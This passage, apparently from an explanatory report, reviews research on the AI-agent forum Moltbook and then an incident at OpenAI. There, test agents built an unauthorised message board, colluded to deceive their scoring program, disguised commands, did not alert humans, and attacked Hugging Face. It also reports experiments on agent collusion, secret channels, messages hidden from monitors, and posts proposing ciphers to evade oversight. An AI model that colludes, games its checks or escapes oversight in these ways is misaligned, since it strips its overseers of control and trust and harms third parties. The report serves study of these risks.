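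Holtz's results count against the early claims of a "hivemind", which would require agents to keep responding to one another beyond a single comment. They fit the sceptics' view that Moltbook mostly reproduced the appearance of a forum. Holtz left open whether the agents were imitating human social life or interacting in a different way. He also warned that he couldn't verify whether agents, people or simple scripts had written the messages, so his study can't determine whether agents were role-playing or people were staging the posts.

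His figures for subject matter also need careful reading. He found words related to identity in 68.1% of unique messages, but this may overstate how often agents wrote about themselves, because his list includes "think", "feel" and "being", which are common in messages about other things. Using a narrower list, Ning Li found talk of consciousness in about a tenth of the content.

### Did agents change one another?

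Agents could influence one another without replying, just as people often absorb ideas from forums where they never write. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, by Ming Li and colleagues, therefore examined whether agents' own posts changed. The researchers define socialisation as a change in an agent's behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, excluding drift that would have happened anyway and the effects of outside events.

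The researchers used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then averaged the lists for each day and compared the daily averages using a similarity score that reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction. After the first burst of activity, the daily averages were almost identical, but individual posts remained very different from one another and new phrases kept replacing old ones.

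The site as a whole was therefore stable, but its agents weren't growing more alike. The stable average is not very surprising, since the average of thousands of varied posts changes little from day to day unless many agents shift in the same direction.

Individual agents didn't noticeably adapt their later posts to the feedback on earlier ones, and they didn't become more like the agents they interacted with. The researchers call this "interaction without influence". They also found no lasting leaders, and agents sometimes referred to influential figures who didn't exist. An agent's underlying model or initial prompt seemed to affect its behavior more than the agents it interacted with did, which would make sense for software that reloads the same persona file at the start of every session.

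This is the best evidence against the fear that moderately capable agents would radicalise one another on Moltbook. But it concerns general patterns, and a handful of agents could have changed a great deal without affecting those patterns. The paper also assumes that agents wrote the posts. If owners were choosing the topics, they were responsible for some of the stubbornness that the researchers found.

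A comparison of texts also cannot detect what an agent did after reading. The agents that visited an outside website in the experiment behind Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* might have continued to write as before. Their visits would meet Alexander's test of real causes and effects, but would not show up in the socialisation study. The two results are compatible because a post could get an agent to follow a link without changing its interests or opinions.

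### The influence of the instruction files

*Form Without Function* documents the same weak social interaction in more detail, using 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days, ending on 9 March. It found that 91.4% of post authors never returned to comment under their own posts, and that in 85.6% of discussions no comment received a reply. A program trained to recognise arguments found no connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases, and disagreement in only 0.01%.

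The agents paid little attention to the purpose of each submolt either. Posts in the travel and chess submolts were about other subjects. About 63% of all posts were in one general submolt, and most of those were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens. Moltbook's instructions had used that submolt in every posting example.

This led the researchers to look at the instructions themselves. They compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's files and measured what happened after six changes:

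| Date (2026) | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with a comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first day | First-day actions fell 88% |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the general submolt | Such posts there fell 83% |
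| 25 February | Puzzle before publication, looser rules on following | Daily posts rose 160%, and the share of spam nearly doubled |
| About 1 March | New checklist for each visit | Daily posts fell 48% |

The 88% figure for the first-day limits is weaker evidence about the agents than it appears, because the site may block the twenty-first comment whether or not an agent tries to obey. The March checklist is more interesting because it told agents "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and the number of posts then nearly halved. It also told them to upvote what they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The researchers had only four days of data after this change, and the new file altered several things at once.

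They conclude that agents follow explicit steps and ignore general advice. The evidence suggests this but doesn't prove it, since Moltbook was also gaining and losing thousands of agents throughout the period. The conclusion fits the earlier finding about "my human", a phrase that came from the site's own file.

If the researchers are right, both popular explanations of the posts leave out the important influence of Moltbook's operator. An agent could act without an order from its owner and still be following the operator's instructions. When thousands of agents did the same thing at once, they might have been following instructions in a shared file rather than coordinating with one another. The study can't show how much this explains the posts that frightened people, because the site's suggestions did not include founding a religion or calling for a purge.

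### Patterns that resemble human forums

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, covers the longest period of these studies. Its October version includes more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. De Marzo and colleagues found that the site as a whole followed, in many respects, the statistical patterns that researchers had found on Reddit and Twitter.

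A few posts and submolts received most of the attention, while most received very little. The growth of a discussion also slowed in a familiar way, roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age. The researchers found this pattern in posts from every month between February and August, so it wasn't just a product of the launch. Some other early patterns did disappear. For example, the curve that first described the number of comments per post no longer fitted well over the longer period.

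Agents differed most clearly from people in how they upvoted. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has roughly ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it had only about six times as many, since upvotes grew in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues tested and ruled out downvotes, the author's reputation, contentious subjects and a limit on early voting as explanations. The Passau researchers suggest the difference arose because commenting was part of an agent's regular checklist long before upvoting was.

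De Marzo's team also found more branching than one might expect from the Passau figures. Among discussions with at least 25 comments, only 13.2% were completely flat. But longer discussions mostly became wider instead of deeper, with a median depth of three. Small discussions are far more common, which helps explain why so many in the Passau data were flat.

These similarities support the modest claim that there was some collective behavior on Moltbook, but they don't show that the agents had formed a society. Holtz had already pointed out that very unequal activity and short paths between members appear in many networks that aren't social. A ranking system that shows popular posts to more readers can produce much of the inequality, whether the readers are people, agents or scripts.

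The researchers had to discard a lot of activity to see the patterns. Spam had flooded fewer than 1% of the posts, but those posts held about half of the stored comments. De Marzo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully verify how independently the agents acted, but argue that the volume of activity makes constant human control implausible. This is a good argument about millions of ordinary comments, but it is weaker for a single manifesto, which a person could write in a few minutes.

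## March to December 2026: how the episode was judged later

Moltbook was still running in December 2026, ten months after its launch, with a new owner and a test meant to stop people from posting.

### The puzzle for agents

In early February, Gal Nagli of Wiz complained to Fortune (2026) that nobody was checking what was real on Moltbook. Later that month, the site began to set agents a puzzle when they submitted a post. The puzzle was a maths problem about lobsters, written in garbled text, with a time limit too short for most people. It reversed the idea of a CAPTCHA, a test that people pass easily and programs find hard.

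Critics pointed out that a person could use a script to have a model solve the puzzle, then publish whatever they liked. Even without such a script, solving the puzzle shows only that a model was available when the post went up, not that it wrote the post or chose the subject. An owner who dictated a manifesto to an agent might not notice the test, because the agent would solve it as part of posting. At best, the puzzle kept out people pasting in text by hand. It did little against spam, whose share of posts rose after the change.

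On 3 March, Schneier drew a broader lesson from the confusion over authorship. He said it was "mostly right" to see Moltbook as a preview of what the researcher Juergen Nittner II calls the "LOL WUT Theory". Nittner expects AI-generated material to become so easy to make and so hard to detect that people stop trusting anything online. One of Schneier's readers objected that people can still judge the source when tone and style no longer help. Evidence from Moltbook partly supports the objection, since Harlan Stewart had traced the accounts behind two of the viral posts to people selling apps, without analysing the writing. In September, Nittner returned to the discussion and reported that his own feeds were filling with material he found hard to tell from reality, though this is only one person's impression.

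### What Meta wanted

Meta bought Moltbook in March and did not disclose the price. Its spokesperson praised the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory", according to The Next Web. In a post quoted by The Decoder, Meta's Vishal Shah wrote that the team had given agents a way to verify their identity and connect "on their human's behalf", and that this established "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners".

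Neither statement mentions religions, private languages or an emerging society. Meta said it was buying a way for agents to find one another while working for people, whereas readers in January had been excited and frightened by the agents' independence.

The registry was also one of the weakest parts of the site. Claiming an agent was optional, and Jamieson O'Reilly's Grok account had shown that verification proved little. Shah was describing what Meta hoped to build more than what Moltbook had. A working registry would still be useful. The Institute for Security and Technology worries that one operator can run or hijack a fleet of agents, make them appear to agree, and deny owning them. Reliable ownership records would make that denial harder, though they would not show who chose the words of the viral posts.

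Shah said that existing customers could keep using the site temporarily. On 6 June, the homepage listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 (about 7%) were "human-verified". Registrations had passed 1.5 million in the first six days and not quite doubled over the next four months.

Activity on Moltbook fell after the first 40 days. *Form Without Function* collected about 1.3 million posts from that period, roughly 33,000 a day. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* has just over 4 million posts up to early October. If the two collections are comparable, the average after 9 March was about 13,000 posts a day, and daily comments fell by a similar proportion. This estimate is rough because two teams gathered the data and the later totals are rounded. But it suggests that Sam Altman was reasonable to say that Moltbook was "maybe" a passing fad, since the site survived with much less activity.

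This would have been hard to see from the front page. Zenity Labs had found that some posts stayed in the "Hot" section for more than 17 days, and that many posts there showed between 43,000 and 113,000 comments. On Reddit, new posts would have replaced them as interest faded.

### February's predictions

The first dated prediction was the agents' strike planned for 1 March. There seems to be no published account of whether it happened. A large strike is unlikely, since thousands of agents striking would probably have attracted attention, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had counted only three agents behind the plan. Changing models for a day leaves no trace on the forum, so only the agents' owners and the companies supplying the models could have known.

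The number of daily posts fell around that date, but the plan did not involve fewer posts, and Moltbook's new checklist is a more likely cause. This part of Alexander's test therefore has no result.

He also expected Moltbook to become more "real" as agents became able to finish longer tasks. At the rate he assumed, their time horizon would have reached about 16 hours by early December, though that is a projection, not a measurement of the models then in use. Nothing published since appears to describe a Moltbook religion, strike or software project that had a lasting effect on agents' work elsewhere.

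The most urgent prediction was about security. Several specialists feared that attackers would use Moltbook to hijack agents in large numbers, and a Fortune headline on 2 February used the phrase "disaster waiting to happen". No such attack seems to have become public. InternetUA's *ШІ не захопив світ, але проблема вже існує* (2026), a Ukrainian article whose title means "AI has not taken over the world, but the problem already exists", was still warning readers about the site on 29 June, citing findings from February. It would probably have mentioned a mass hijacking if one had been known by then.

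Ten months without a known disaster count against the expectation that one was imminent, but they don't refute the specialists' warnings, which mostly described what an attacker could do. O'Reilly and Nagli had also helped to close the most dangerous hole within days.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July, agents at OpenAI provided a much better documented case of AI agents talking to one another. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and meant to keep the agents isolated. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board that nobody had authorised. Some 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

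OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at the company for six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. These agents worked together to deceive the program that would score them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked.

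The published comparisons with Moltbook came from journalists. AI researchers seem to have discussed the Hugging Face attack without saying much about the earlier forum. In *Yes, we should be very worried about the Hugging Face hack*, Ingram (2026) wrote that the message board used by OpenAI's agents reminded him of Moltbook, but with "real agents engaged in subterfuge" in place of a "pseudo-AI social-media sideshow". 字母榜's *人类最恐惧的事情还是发生了* (2026; roughly, "What humans feared most has happened after all"), a Chinese technology article, argued that people's earlier fears about Moltbook had been somewhat early rather than absurd. It also noted that people had built Moltbook for agents, while OpenAI's agents had made their own meeting place.

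| | Moltbook | OpenAI's message board |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Schlicht, using his agent | The agents |
| Who ran the agents | Thousands of owners, whose instructions are mostly unknown | OpenAI, which had given them tests |
| Main evidence | Public posts and screenshots | Over a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning |
| Known effects elsewhere | Small, such as visits to a website in Zenity's experiment | An attack on another company |

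The transcripts make the greatest difference because they let the investigators follow an agent as it discovered the board, considered whether to join and then acted. The investigators did not have to infer whether a person was behind a post from its timing, as Ning Li had.

Even these records had faults. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, quotes them admitting that they could not rule out that the model had lied to them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note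 it.

Some of the messages and reasoning sounded as theatrical as anything on Moltbook. One agent reacted to finding the board with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". The agents who wrote this way also broke into another company's systems, whereas Moltbook was full of similar language and very little followed from it. A melodramatic style is therefore poor evidence of whether anything serious will follow.

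The attack also weakens Alexander's argument that short time horizons kept agents from continuing what they had founded. OpenAI's agents were newer and more capable, but they also kept projects going by sharing the work. Some coordinated others, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group did things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even if it ran for a very long time. According to 字母榜, OpenAI had deleted an earlier board in July, and within days the agents found another way to communicate. Moltbook's agents had no comparable common goal, which may explain their abandoned projects just as well as their short time horizon does.

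Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and because they tended to help their "peers". Newton reports that between three and six agents briefly considered alerting a human about cheating or other unwanted behaviour, but none did. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents hated people. Their behaviour is much closer to ControlAI's worry in February about groups that escape human control than to the manifestos that frightened Bryan Johnson.

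The case doesn't show what Moltbook's agents would have done with more time, because OpenAI had relaxed some of the usual safeguards for the test and most agents on Moltbook seemed to run on a different company's model. It also doesn't make any of the viral posts more genuine. 字母榜 is right that people had good reason to fear secret coordination between agents, but many of them had based that fear on poor evidence.

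The article also describes experiments that tested group behaviour under known conditions, which Moltbook could not offer. In April, Anthropic had a single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 advise a fictional bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The copy refused to charge people with poor credit higher interest. A team of copies designed a highly profitable scheme aimed at customers in low-income areas, and members who raised ethical objections were ignored or left out by the others. In May, researchers at Dalhousie University and the Vector Institute told agents in a game that using a secret channel was unfair and would harm others, then offered them the channel. Most of the 12 models used it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused.

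These results support Scale AI's argument that tests of single models can miss what a group will do. They also show that the outcome depends heavily on the model. 字母榜 concedes that the experiments don't prove that AIs naturally band together, since researchers arranged the situations.

Later research weakened ControlAI's doubt that agents could hide their communication. A June study found that advanced coding agents with suitable tools could build systems for hiding messages in ordinary text. In October, Stine Beltoft and colleagues published an analysis of more than 500 Moltbook posts that proposed new languages, some to save computing costs and others to evade oversight. One proposal, Symbiotica, was a cipher made of symbols with hidden strings of data. The posts show that the idea was common enough to study, but not that other agents learned or used the proposed languages.

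Several people who had argued about Moltbook also commented on the July events. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that readers would have dismissed the story as "too on the nose" if it had been fiction. Alex Hanna, one of the three critics who had called Moltbook hype, again pointed to security, wishing that AI companies would spend more time on network security and "a little less time vibe coding" (LampLighter, 2026, *OpenAI Agents Rebuilt Internal Message Board*). Better security might well have stopped the attack, but poor security doesn't explain why hundreds of agents joined in.

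Cotra was much more alarmed, calling the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She thought it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, because the agents were more cooperative, deceptive and ambitious than she had expected. None of the safety organisations, except perhaps PauseAI, had made nearly such strong claims about Moltbook based on its posts. The mood within OpenAI also differed from Altman's in February. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes the OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon as seeming "spooked".

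Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that OpenAI's response will include training models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels. This training might also make an agent less likely to obey a planted post on Moltbook, though an owner who sends an agent there has, in a sense, approved the channel.

### Nobody measured the human reaction

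Researchers analysed millions of posts by agents, but there seems to be no survey or content analysis of how experts, the press or the public reacted to Moltbook. Claims that most experts were alarmed, or that most dismissed the site, therefore rest on the views of prominent commentators, mainly people with many followers on X, people whom reporters already knew and people with something to sell or campaign for. Such claims leave out any AI researchers who looked at the site briefly and said nothing about it publicly.

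News outlets repeat one another, so counting their articles would overstate the number of independent opinions. On 29 June, InternetUA reported the view of Dhruv Batra, the former Facebook researcher who compared the alarm to the panic of 2017. It took this from the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which had taken it from a Fortune article published almost five months earlier. A count would record three sceptical articles, all based on the same interview.
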